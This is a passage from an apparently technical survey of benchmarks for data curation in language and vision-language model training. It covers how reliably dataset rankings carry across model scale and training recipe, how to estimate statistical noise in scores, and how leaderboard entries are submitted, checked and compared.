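| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 | +3.6 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 | +1.5 |
| All 33 core tests | 50.6 | 51.7 | +1.1 |

A developer who wants a 2B model to process invoices would do better with FineVision, despite its lower average score. The overall ranking at this scale depends on the mix of tests the organisers chose for the core set, and a few more document tests would have reversed it.

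DCVLM-Baseline's lead over FineVision grows from 1.1 points at 25 billion training tokens to 5.4 at 200 billion, but repetition may account for some of the increase. FineVision has 17 million images and 9.5 billion tokens of answers. InternVL-2.5 uses 256 tokens for each tile, so even if every image took up the full 12 tiles and a thumbnail, the images would come to about 57 billion tokens, and the whole dataset, with questions and answers, to roughly 70 billion. The 200-billion-token run would therefore go through FineVision about three times, and more often if many images need fewer tiles. The 25-billion-token run would repeat much less of it, or none. DCVLM-Baseline draws on a far larger corpus and can avoid some of this repetition, so part of its growing lead may come from having more data, which is a real advantage for a developer, rather than from better proportions.

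### Why filtering may have had little left to do

DataComp and DCLM start from raw web data, whereas DataComp-VLM's corpus comes from existing open datasets and earlier research projects, according to EuroHPC JU. Many of those datasets' creators had already removed broken images and bad captions, or had written the examples specifically for training, so further filtering has less to improve.

The same filter could easily help in a raw pool and do harm in a curated one. Suppose it removes half of the useless examples and, by mistake, a tenth of the useful ones. In a raw pool of 100 examples, 10 of them useful, it keeps 9 useful examples and 45 useless ones, raising the useful share from 10% to about 17%. In a curated pool of 100 examples, 90 of them useful, it keeps 81 useful examples and 5 useless ones, raising the useful share only from 90% to about 94%. It also discards nine useful examples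 from the curated pool, which means more repetition if the training budget is large.

The main finding of Farina and colleagues fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because filters that judge multimodal data badly would produce the same result. For example, "What is the total?" is a good question about a receipt but barely describes one, so it would probably get a low CLIP score. A filter that ranked the whole corpus by CLIP score might discard instruction data and keep captions, which would shift the mixture in the wrong direction.

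Running the same filter separately on raw and curated sources, with the proportions between sources held constant, would help separate the two explanations. If earlier curation is the reason, the filter should help with the raw sources and do little for the curated ones. If the filter measures the quality of this sort of data poorly, it should do little for either. The proportions need to stay constant because a filter can change the mixture as a side effect, as FineWeb-Edu's classifier does with web pages.

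Some evidence from a narrower contest suggests that filtering can still help with data that people have already selected. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* uses a 2025 visual reasoning challenge that fixes the training schedule and evaluation and mainly varies the data. It compares several curation methods, including changing the dataset's size, increasing its diversity and adding rewritten synthetic examples. At equal dataset size, selecting examples by their difficulty for a model, from a source well matched to the task, gave the largest gains. Much of the improvement over random selection came from OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level science and mathematics problems.

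Difficulty differs from quality in the usual sense. An easy question with a correct answer is a good example, and an earlier curator would have had no reason to remove it, but a model that can already answer it learns little from it. So the finding that mixing beats filtering probably applies best to filters that look for the same faults as earlier curators did. Choosing individual examples may still help once a pool is clean.

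### A company's matched comparison

DatologyAI's researchers also kept the architecture, training recipe and compute fixed and changed only the data. They started with about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of instruction data in which other models had rewritten many of the answers. They removed duplicates, filtered the examples, adjusted the mixture and added synthetic data. Then they trained models on the original and curated versions for 25 billion tokens each, using Qwen3 language models and the SigLIP2 vision encoder.

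At the 2B scale, curation raised the average on 20 public tests by 11.7 points. The table divides the tests by whether DatologyAI had used them to guide its curation. The first row is calculated from the averages the company published for the other groups.

| Tests | Number | Original data | Curated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects, used as a guide | 4 | 31.1 | 65.1 | 34.0 |
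| Other tests used as a guide | 7 | 68.8 | 73.6 | 4.8 |
| Tests not used as a guide | 9 | 52.2 | 59.4 | 7.2 |

In the first four tests, a model must find an object in an image from a text description. These tests account for more than half of the total gain, and without them the average improvement is about 6 points. DatologyAI generated synthetic data for selected abilities, so the gain on these tests may come mostly from teaching the model a task that the original data covered poorly.

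The third row is better evidence of a general improvement. Scores rose on all nine of those tests, including a gain of about 3 points on BLINK, which requires comparing several images, although each training example contained only one.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* therefore shows that a finished instruction dataset can still be improved a lot. It doesn't contradict Farina and colleagues, because the 11.7 points combine the effects of all four changes, and most of the gain could come from the mixture and the synthetic data. The gains were 13.0 points at 1B, 11.7 at 2B and 14.0 at 4B, so the advantage lasted as the models grew but didn't increase steadily.

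DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Technical Deep-Dive*, an earlier post about curating DataComp's image-text pairs, described the company's pipeline as "productionized". With a matched recipe, the company could not give its own data a better model, but it still chose the baseline and the tests. Its claim that its model came within 1.8 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B with about 87 times less training compute is weaker evidence about data, because the two models had different recipes. Qwen3-VL had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which DatologyAI's model had not.

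DatologyAI did repeat its training runs with different random seeds. Scores for individual abilities had a standard deviation of 2.47 points on the original data and 0.82 on the curated data. If DataComp-VLM's 2B runs vary as much as DatologyAI's runs on the original data, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The gaps of 6 and 7 points between FineVision and DCVLM-Baseline would then probably be real, but the gaps of 1.5 points on vision-centric and text-only tests could easily be due to chance.

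## Checking whether a ranking of datasets can be trusted

A dataset that wins one of these benchmarks may lose with a larger model or a different learning rate, and its win may have come from a lucky training run. This matters to developers because they usually compare datasets on small models and then train one large model on the winner.

### Changing the scale

Gadre and colleagues ranked their filters at each DataComp scale and found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between pairs of scales. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating text. Scores at 7B-1x correlated at 0.838 with those at 400M-1x, 0.956 with those at 1B-1x, and 0.982 with those at 3B-1x. The 3B-1x scale uses models with 2.8 billion parameters and replaces 1B-5x in a later version of the DCLM paper.

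DCLM's three figures are Pearson correlations, although Li and colleagues call them rank correlations. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and it can be nearly 1 even if the best datasets change places. Suppose five datasets score 10, 20, 30, 31 and 32 with a small model, and 20, 30, 42, 41 and 40 with a large one. Pearson's r is 0.99 because the two weak datasets stay far below the rest. But the top three reverse order, and the rank correlation is only 0.6. A developer who chose the best dataset for the small model would get the third-best for the large one.

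A correlation is easier to interpret as the share of pairs of datasets that keep their order. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, that share is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For DCLM, the formula estimates that about 82% of pairs keep their order at 400M-1x, 91% at 1B-1x and 94% at 3B-1x. A similar conversion of DataComp's range gives about 76% to 86%. These estimates are rough. In the example with five datasets, the formula gives 95%, but only seven of the ten pairs keep their order.

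The ranking of two filters reverses in DataComp's own baselines. The table compares the CLIP-score filter with a stricter one, used to build DataComp-1B, that also requires images to resemble ImageNet's.

| Scale | Pairs kept, CLIP score | Pairs kept, both filters | Average, CLIP score | Average, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 3.8 million | 1.4 million | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| medium | 38 million | 14 million | 0.328 | 0.328 |
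| large | 384 million | 140 million | 0.529 | 0.537 |
| xlarge | 3.8 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.650 | 0.663 |

A group that tested only at the small scale would have rejected the filter that produced the organisers' best dataset. Despite the tie at medium scale, the stricter filter was already ahead on ImageNet but behind on retrieval (0.231 against 0.251).

The reversal probably isn't due to chance. On ImageNet, the stricter filter scored 1.2 points lower at small scale (3.9% against 5.1%) and 5.3 points higher at large scale (63.1% against 57.8%). ImageNet scores hardly varied between Nicolicioiu and colleagues' small-scale runs. The averages varied noticeably between those runs, so they would leave some doubt on their own.

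The likely cause is the number of different pairs. Repetition is the same at every scale, but nine passes over 1.4 million pairs give a model much less variety than nine passes over 140 million. A small benchmark is therefore biased against strict filters when the pool shrinks with the training budget.

### How often small runs pick the better corpus

In *DataDecide*, the most thorough test of small-scale rankings, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 25 corpora, including C4, Dolma, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Many were variants of these, with a source removed, a different quality filter, or two datasets mixed in different proportions.

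For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. A seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data. They trained 1,050 models in total, but below 1 billion parameters, the runs with the second and third seeds stopped a quarter of the way through. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times as many as DCLM's 1x scales.

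Magnusson and colleagues then took every pair of corpora and checked if the small models picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models. They defined the true winner by the mean over three seeds on ten multiple-choice tests. The share of correct picks is the decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = (pairs with the same winner at both sizes) / (all pairs)

With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and random picks would be right for about 150 of them. Picks based on models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80%, or roughly 240. Compute in these experiments grows with the square of the model's size, so training a model this small takes only about 2% of the compute needed for one with a billion parameters.

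Decision accuracy counts every pair of datasets equally, so an accuracy of 80% could be good or bad for a developer, depending on which pairs the small models get wrong. Picking the worse of two nearly identical versions of DCLM-Baseline would barely affect the final model, while choosing C4 over DCLM-Baseline would make it much worse. A developer who wants the best of 25 corpora also doesn't care whether the small models put the 18th and 19th in the right order.

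Magnusson and colleagues tried to do better by fitting a trend to several small models for each corpus and extending it to the target size. Their standard method has two steps, with C for compute and L for the model's loss on the test answers:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first formula predicts how the loss falls as compute grows, and the second turns the loss into a test score. Together they can, in principle, detect a corpus that starts behind and later overtakes another, which a ranking at one size can't do. But none of the eight versions tested gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size. The trend lines often crossed, and it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. Each version also has several constants to estimate from a limited number of noisy runs, which may be why the extra flexibility didn't help.

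These results cover only one ratio of tokens to parameters and a target model of only a billion parameters. A developer can't use them to judge how well a ranking at 1 billion parameters predicts the ranking at 70 billion.

### Changing the recipe

If a ranking depends on the fixed learning rate, the top-ranked dataset may be the one that best suits that rate. Li and colleagues tested this by training 1B-1x models on three datasets with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. When they changed the learning rate, they adjusted the weight decay to keep the product of the two constant. The table shows the CORE scores.

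| Setting | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline | Lead over RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 | 4.5 |
| Learning rate × 0.1 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| Learning rate × 10 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight decay × 0.1 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 | 5.3 |
| Weight decay × 10 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 4.6 |

The order on CORE is the same in every row. On EXTENDED it changes once, when weight decay is ten times higher and C4 is narrowly ahead of RedPajama (12.0 against 11.9). The gaps are much less stable than the order. RedPajama's lead over C4 ranges from 0.7 to 3.3 points. The size of a published gap between two datasets therefore depends partly on the recipe, even if which dataset wins does not.

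Li and colleagues conclude that gains from better data and better hyperparameters are largely independent and add up. Their own results at 7B-1x fit this only loosely, because the fastText filter helped more with the better hyperparameters. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the filter raised CORE by 2.7 points, from 38.3 to 41.0. At 0.001, with lower weight decay, it raised CORE by 4.4 points, from 39.7 to 44.1.

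The training settings at 7B may also favor DCLM-Baseline, because Li and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by testing four combinations on an earlier version of that dataset. The advantage is probably small. The four scores ranged from 43.8 to 44.8 across a tenfold range of learning rates, so another good dataset would lose several points only if it were much more sensitive to these settings.

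#### Other architectures and batch sizes

Li and colleagues also tried two other architectures. One was a slightly modified transformer with the activation function and type of normalisation used in Google's Gemma. The other was Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. They report that dataset scores on each of these correlated highly with scores on the standard architecture, which suggests that the best datasets don't work well only with one model design. But they give no figure for the correlation, and even if it is high, the top datasets could still rank in a different order.

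DataComp has more detailed results for seven filters at medium scale. Doubling the batch size gave a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original order on ImageNet and 0.98 on the 38-test average. Replacing the vision transformer with ConvNeXt, an image model built on convolutions, gave 1.0 on ImageNet and 0.87 on the average. With seven filters, swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation only to 0.96, so the top filter can change even when the correlation is this high. The stricter filter that had tied with the CLIP score at medium scale fell behind it with the larger batch, by 0.311 to 0.324.

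### The case against one fixed recipe

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that using the same hyperparameters for every dataset answers the wrong question. A company that has chosen a dataset then tunes the training settings for it. The best dataset is therefore the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

best dataset = the D that minimises [ min over λ of loss(D, λ) ]

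where λ stands for the hyperparameters. A fixed-recipe benchmark instead compares loss(D, λ₀) at one preset λ₀. A dataset can do well at λ₀ and have less potential than a rival that needs a different setting.

Their main example compares DCLM-Baseline with a stricter version, from which they had removed more of the repetitive text. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each, with three seeds. The original did better on both validation loss and the average of five tests at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate. Both rates were within the range practitioners commonly use.

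A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. For one training step at learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ −ηg + (η²/2)h

Here g measures how closely the training step's direction matches the direction that would improve validation loss, and h measures how much curvature in the loss reduces the improvement. Suppose dataset A has g = 1.0 and h = 100, while dataset B has g = 0.9 and h = 60. At η = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.00095 and B by 0.00087, so A looks better. At η = 0.01, A lowers it by 0.005 and B by 0.006, so B looks better. The ranking changes at η = 0.005.

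At very small learning rates the h term almost disappears, leaving only g. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training small models at a rate between 0.00001 and 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than normal, and ranking datasets by the models' validation loss. The resulting models perform poorly, but this does not matter if they are used only to rank the data.

They tested the idea on 23 datasets, with more than 20,000 training runs in all. They tuned the hyperparameters of the larger model, GPT-2 Large, for each dataset and used the best result. At normal learning rates, the rankings from three kinds of small model had correlations below 0.75 with the GPT-2 Large ranking. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlations rose above 0.92. By the same conversion as before, the share of dataset pairs in the right order rose from less than 78% to more than 88%.

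They also measured how much performance a developer would lose by trusting the small models. If the developer tried only the top few candidates at full size, training the small models at normal learning rates could lead to a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given. Very small learning rates made this gap much smaller.

#### How far the remedy reaches

One reason for caution is that g largely measures how similar the training data is to the validation text. Wang and colleagues used the Pile, a mixed collection of text, for validation, and ten of their 23 datasets were mixtures of the Pile's own sources, so a measure of similarity to the Pile should do well there. They also found better agreement on most of the standard tests they tried, so similarity to the Pile isn't the whole explanation. But a benchmark that adopted their method would favour datasets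 resembling whatever validation text it chose.

The theoretical support is also limited. Wang and colleagues prove that small learning rates preserve the order of two datasets for wide random-feature models. Training these models adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of random features, while training a language model also changes the features. The experiments go up to a billion parameters and use each training example once, so they don't cover DataComp, where most good entries repeat their data several times.

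The criticism applies to DataDecide too. Magnusson and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for the model's size but not for the dataset, so their 80% is the share of pairs on which two untuned rankings agree. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation just under 0.75 at normal learning rates, which is equivalent to agreement on about 78% of pairs. The two estimates are close, although they come from different datasets and tests. The two groups disagree mostly about whether four pairs in five is good enough and whether the target ranking should allow for tuning.

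DCLM's stable order and Wang and colleagues' reversal are also compatible. C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline differ in many ways and score several points apart, while the two versions of DCLM-Baseline differ only in how much repetition they contain. A fixed recipe can probably separate very different datasets but not small variations on a good one. Unfortunately, later entries to a benchmark tend to be such variations.

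If organisers let every entrant tune the learning rate, trying five settings at 7B-1x would take about 18,500 H100 hours per entry instead of 3,700. Picking the best of five noisy runs also rewards luck, so every entrant would need the same number of attempts. As a compromise that takes less compute, organisers could keep the fixed recipe for the main score and repeat the closest comparisons at two or three other learning rates.

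### Tests that can't separate datasets

A ranking can also fail because the test is too hard for the models. In DCLM's evaluation code, every 1B model scores around 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. Small differences around that level mean little, because a model that always answers "C" scores whatever share of the questions have C as the answer, which may not be exactly 25%.

Part of the difficulty is the format. DCLM's code shows the model four lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. A model may have learned that plants absorb carbon dioxide but not how to express this by predicting "B". LightEval, a testing tool from Hugging Face, compares the probabilities of the complete answers instead. With this method, Li and colleagues found that 1B models scored above chance on MMLU.

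LightEval's method of scoring MMLU works better for small models but worse for large ones. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B all scored between 43% and 44% with LightEval, but between 56% and 62% when choosing letters. At the 7B-2x scale, models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM-Baseline scored about the same with LightEval, but the DCLM-Baseline model led by almost ten points when choosing letters. DCLM-Baseline may do more to teach the multiple-choice format, or LightEval may give stronger models similar scores despite real differences in knowledge. These scores don't show which explanation is right, and the size of DCLM-Baseline's lead on MMLU depends on the scoring method.

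#### Using probabilities instead of right answers

A more general remedy is to record the probability a small model gives the correct answer. If one dataset raises that probability from 10% to 20% and a wrong answer stays at 30%, accuracy doesn't change, but the probability shows the improvement.

With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues could predict which corpus would be better at 1 billion parameters more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests. They used 0.01% of the target model's compute, about enough to fully train a model with 10 million parameters. They were still predicting the target model's ordinary accuracy, the score that developers care about. As the small models approached the target's size, the measure lost its advantage and the small models' ordinary accuracy was usually the better predictor, perhaps because a model can make the right answer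 more likely while making a wrong one more likely still.

On two mathematics tests, decisions based on this measure stayed close to chance. More than 80% were correct only when Magnusson and colleagues also judged the large models by probability instead of accuracy, which changes what counts as the better dataset.

#### Signal and noise

In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers look for a way to tell in advance which tests are useful. They define

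signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = (standard deviation over the last few checkpoints) / mean score

The signal comes from comparing models trained on different data with similar compute, and the noise comes from comparing a single run's successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Neither alone was closely related to decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with it across tests.

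A test can rank datasets reliably only if their scores differ by more than each score fluctuates. Scores on ARC Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model's training run. Comparing two similar datasets by a single final score on it could easily put them in the wrong order.

Heineman and colleagues also compared ordinary scores with bits per byte. This is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's probabilities, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and the share of decisions that 150-million-parameter models got right.

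| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decisions right, usual score | Decisions right, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Social IQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (coding) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

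On GSM8K, the usual score did slightly worse than chance. Bits per byte did much better on most tests, but these figures use bits per byte for both the small and the large model, so they show only that the ranking stays stable as models grow. DataDecide's results suggest that the ranking may not predict which large model will solve more mathematics problems.

Adding questions doesn't necessarily make a ranking more reliable. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that decisions based on the best 16 were 2.6 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the full exam. Half of the 20 subjects known to have many faulty questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. A benchmark could therefore make its score more reliable by dropping some tests, provided that the organisers choose which to drop before looking at the entries.

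DCLM's CORE score would be a good candidate for such a check. It includes BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which was almost useless for choosing data in DataDecide. The only models whose BoolQ results predicted the final ranking of datasets better than chance were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter target models. At that size, BoolQ probably adds more noise than information to a dataset's CORE score.

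### How much noise a score contains

Some noise comes from the choice of test questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically change with the same number of different questions of the same kind. COPA, one of CORE's 22 tests, has 100 questions about causes and effects, each with two options. At 70% accuracy, its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. Centring rescales the score so that guessing earns 0 instead of 50%, which doubles the standard error to 9.2 points. CORE is the average of the 22 centred scores, so COPA alone can easily move it by about 9.2 / 22, or 0.42 points.

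Other small tests add to this. Repeat Copy Logic has 32 questions, in which a model must follow instructions about copying text, and the Winograd test has 273 about what a pronoun refers to. If a model gets 30% on the first, where guessing earns nothing, and 70% on the second, which has two options, they contribute about 0.37 and 0.25 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

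√(0.42² + 0.37² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.6

These three tests have only 405 questions in total, and they give CORE a standard error of about 0.6 points before counting the other 19 tests. HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, contributes less than 0.03 points each time it appears in CORE.

#### Comparing answers question by question

That calculation treats a single score in isolation. Two models in the same benchmark answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the error cancels out. To take advantage of this, compare the models question by question. Let b be the share of questions that only model A gets right and c the share that only model B gets right. A's lead is b − c, with a standard error of

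√( [b + c − (b − c)²] / n )

Suppose A gets 70 of COPA's 100 questions right and B gets 66, including 8 that only A gets right and 4 that only B gets right. The standard error of the four-point lead is 3.4 points. Treating the scores as independent would give 6.6. Pairing the answers by question about halves the error and requires no extra testing, but a four-point lead on 100 questions is still weak evidence.

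#### Repeating the training run

Pairing doesn't remove the variation between training runs, because a model trained with a different seed learns slightly different things from the same dataset. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found that scores on most tests had standard deviations between runs as high as 2 points for some corpora. Most of DCLM's published comparisons have no error bars for this variation.

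If the standard deviation between runs is s and each dataset gets k runs, the standard error of the difference between the two means is s√(2/k). With s = 2 points, that is 2.8 points for one run each and 1.6 for three. To make a gap g at least twice its standard error, a group needs about

k = 8s² / g²

runs per dataset. Suppose CORE varies by 0.5 points between runs at 1B-1x. A gap of 1 point, the lead of DCLM's fastText filter over the runner-up, would need two runs of each, and preferably more because two runs give a poor estimate of s. A gap of 0.2 points, like some in the middle of the same table, would need 50 runs of each, or 24,000 H100 hours altogether. Few people would want to spend that much to find out which of two filters is 0.2 points better.

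Averaging a model's scores over its last few checkpoints also reduces noise, and it takes much less compute than repeated runs. When Heineman and colleagues used 60-million-parameter models to predict the order of datasets at 1 billion parameters, this raised decision accuracy for the average of 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging can't fully replace repeated runs, because successive checkpoints share most of their training and so can't supply the error bar for a comparison between two datasets. However, tests with noisy checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds, so checkpoints can help a group decide which tests to distrust.

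### A procedure for deciding whether a gap is real

A group that wants to know if dataset A is really better than dataset B could proceed as follows:

1. Before comparing the datasets, drop any test on which models of this size score close to chance, or switch it to a scoring method that gives a signal. Fix the list of tests at this point.
2. Train at least three models on each dataset with different seeds, and average each model's scores over its last few checkpoints.
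3. Calculate the gap between the two means and its standard error from the variation between runs. Check the error from the choice of questions as well, using paired answers. If the gap is less than about twice either error, treat the datasets as tied or pay for more runs.
4. Repeat the comparison with the learning rate a few times higher and a few times lower. If the winner changes, tune the rate separately for each dataset, with the same number of attempts, and compare the best settings using new seeds.
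5. Repeat the comparison at a larger scale, keeping the ratio of pool to training budget the same. Look at the direction of the gap as well as the winner. A lead that shrinks from 3 points to 1 may disappear at the next scale.
6. If A was the best of many candidates, train it again with new seeds and use only those runs to estimate its lead. The original runs probably overstate it, because good luck helped A to come first.

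## Submitting to a leaderboard and reading one

A leaderboard lists one score per entry and rarely shows how much that score would change if someone repeated the training. Readers have to judge whether the top entry's lead could be due to chance, and how well they can do that depends on what the entrant submitted.

### What an entrant sends

A DCLM entrant may process the data in any way, but must use the organisers' scripts to tokenise it, train the model and run the tests. The last script writes the scores to a file. According to mlfoundations' repository for the project, the entrant then submits this file as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that the maintainers can inspect before accepting. Under DCLM's rules, the entrant should also supply the dataset, or working code that rebuilds it, and a report on how much test material the dataset contains. The organisers flag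 entries that don't comply.

The scripts write records that let a reader, in principle, trace a score back to the raw data. The model's record, for example, names the tokenised dataset. But the tokeniser the project recommends doesn't write its own record, so the entrant copies an old one and edits it by hand.

DataComp collects entries through its testing script, which can upload the results to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The leaderboard shows each method's name, the entrants' names and a link to a paper if there is one. DataComp strongly encourages entrants to upload the list of pairs they chose and the trained model but requires neither, and nobody else can check an entry's score without them.

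### What the organisers take on trust

If the entrant uploads the model, anyone can rerun the tests with little compute, which confirms the score but not how the model was trained. An entrant who raised the learning rate, or slipped test questions into the data, could upload a model that looks normal. Retraining from the published dataset would expose this, but a single run at DCLM's largest scale takes 7,300 H100 hours. The organisers therefore mostly trust entrants to have followed the recipe, though Li and colleagues said they planned to check the highest-scoring entries for contamination themselves. The organisers also can't tell how many datasets a group tried before submitting its best one.

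*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement called Curation-Bench, in which AI coding agents submit datasets and a central program does the training. The program first checks each dataset's size and format and searches it for exact matches and long overlaps with the test questions and answers. It trains a model only if the dataset passes. The agents can't alter the recipe or misreport a score. The organisers have to pay for all the training, but they can afford to because the main task only fine-tunes an existing model on 10,000 examples.

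### Where the boards stand

When the DataComp leaderboard launched, LAION's *Announcing DataComp* promised a workshop at ICCV 2023, a computer-vision conference, to showcase submissions. Two years later, the medium-scale filtering board was still the standard to beat. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon compare their own dataset with the board's leading entries, and the margins they report imply the following scores for early 2025.

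| Medium scale, filtering track | ImageNet | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the board | 38.2% | 0.388 |
| Best on the board using only public resources | 34.6% | 0.373 |
| Shechter and Carmon's dataset | 40.1% | 0.375 |

The entry with the best ImageNet score may not have the best average. The gap between the first two rows shows how much private resources help, such as the captions used to train the DFN.

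Most progress is now reported in papers rather than on the leaderboards. In March 2026, mlfoundations was still inviting DCLM submissions, but the comparison of 7B models on the repository's front page listed only the organisers' own models and well-known ones from others, such as Llama and Mistral. The rewriting and benchmark-targeting methods that have since beaten DCLM-Baseline appeared in papers that changed the tokenizer, the tests or the pool. Companies also announce wins on their own sites. DatologyAI claimed in a blog post that its "most comparable" datasets outperform the top submissions on DataComp's large filtering board. Outsiders would find that claim much harder to examine than a list of chosen pairs.

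Most of this work happens at the smaller scales, partly because they need less compute and partly because they need less storage. The images in DataComp's small pool take up 450 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The medium pool takes 4.5 terabytes and the xlarge pool 450 terabytes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a filter on the small pool and then tried it on 12.8 million medium-pool pairs that the small pool doesn't contain. It selected better data from this slice than OpenAI's CLIP did. That is a good test of whether a filter works on pairs it hasn't seen, but it isn't evidence about larger scales, because the slice is no bigger than the small pool.

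Wizwand's *Language Model Pre-training on Datacomp-LM 400M-1x scale 1.0*, a page that collects results from papers, has three entries for DCLM's smallest scale. DCLM-Baseline combined with a filter called SIEVE ranks first with a CORE score of 17.9, followed by a retrained DCLM-Baseline at 17.61 and a retrained FineWeb-Edu at 16.85. A lead of 0.29 points in a single comparison is too small to establish that SIEVE helps.

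### Why papers retrain the baseline

Both of SIEVE's rivals on that list are marked "reproduced", and retraining a rival is now common practice. It is usually the fairer choice, and in DataComp it has become almost unavoidable because groups no longer have the same pool. Retraining can look suspicious, since researchers have little incentive to make a competitor do well, but a frozen recipe leaves less room for bias because nobody can tune either model.

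| Source | Pool | Pairs obtained | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* | medium | 99.6 million | 78% |
| *Filter Like You Test* | medium | 119 million | 93% |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues | small | 11.49 million | 90% |
| Kang and colleagues | small | 8.77 million | 69% |

The figure in the first row dates from June 2024, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). Dead links alone can't explain the differences in the table. Shechter and Carmon obtained far more of the same pool in work published the following year, and the last two rows come from papers that appeared in the same month. Some groups may have downloaded their copies earlier. Download settings also matter, and DataComp's instructions suggest ways to raise the success rate.

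The losses affect scores. Training on the 99.6 million pairs without any filter gave 16.6% on ImageNet, one percentage point below the 17.6% that Gadre and colleagues got from the full pool, though the average score hardly changed. Shechter and Carmon retrained on the leading published datasets, using only the pairs they had managed to download. The DFN's average fell from 0.373 to 0.364, and the best average among the rivals was 0.378. One version of their own dataset also reached 0.378. It tied with the best rival when both were limited to the same pool of downloaded pairs, though it was a point below the leaderboard's best entry, which scored 0.388.

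### When the benchmark itself changes

Since DCLM replaced its 1B-5x scale with 3B-1x, there have been no new entries to compare with old 1B-5x results. The two scales need similar amounts of compute, but 3B-1x trains a model twice the size on well under half as many tokens. The change also left the two 7B scales as the only way to test a filter under longer training with the same model, which the 1B scales had allowed with less compute.

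Sources disagree about the size of the pool at the smallest scale, 400M-1x. Li and colleagues give 469 billion tokens, while the repository gives 137 billion. A filter that keeps 1% would leave 4.7 billion tokens from the larger pool or 1.4 billion from the smaller one. The training budget is 8.2 billion tokens, so the model would make about two passes over the data or about six. Anyone comparing strict filters at this scale therefore needs to know which pool each group used.

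Then there is the correction to the guessing rates behind CORE. mlfoundations publishes old and new scores side by side:

| Model | CORE, old | CORE, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 7B-1x | 38.7 | 36.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7B-1x | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 7B-2x | 41.9 | 39.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline, 7B-2x | 48.9 | 47.3 |

The correction doesn't change the order, but a new 7B-2x dataset with a corrected score of 48.0 would beat DCLM-Baseline and still look worse than the uncorrected 48.9 in the original paper. In the organisers' own table, Mistral's EXTENDED score rises from 45.1 to 57.0 after the correction, while every other model's falls by one or two points. Phi-3, a few rows down, also has 57.0, so somebody probably copied the wrong number.

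#### Scores that measure something else

CORE has become a convenient general test for language models, and people now use it to compare architectures. Wizwand's *Language Model Evaluation on DCLM Core* ranks an entry called Composer first, with 49.3 in May 2026, followed by several versions of one called AIRAhybrid. The names and labels suggest that the entries differ in model design, which DCLM holds fixed. A reader who took the list for a DCLM leaderboard would probably be wrong to conclude that someone had found a better dataset than DCLM-Baseline at 7B-2x.

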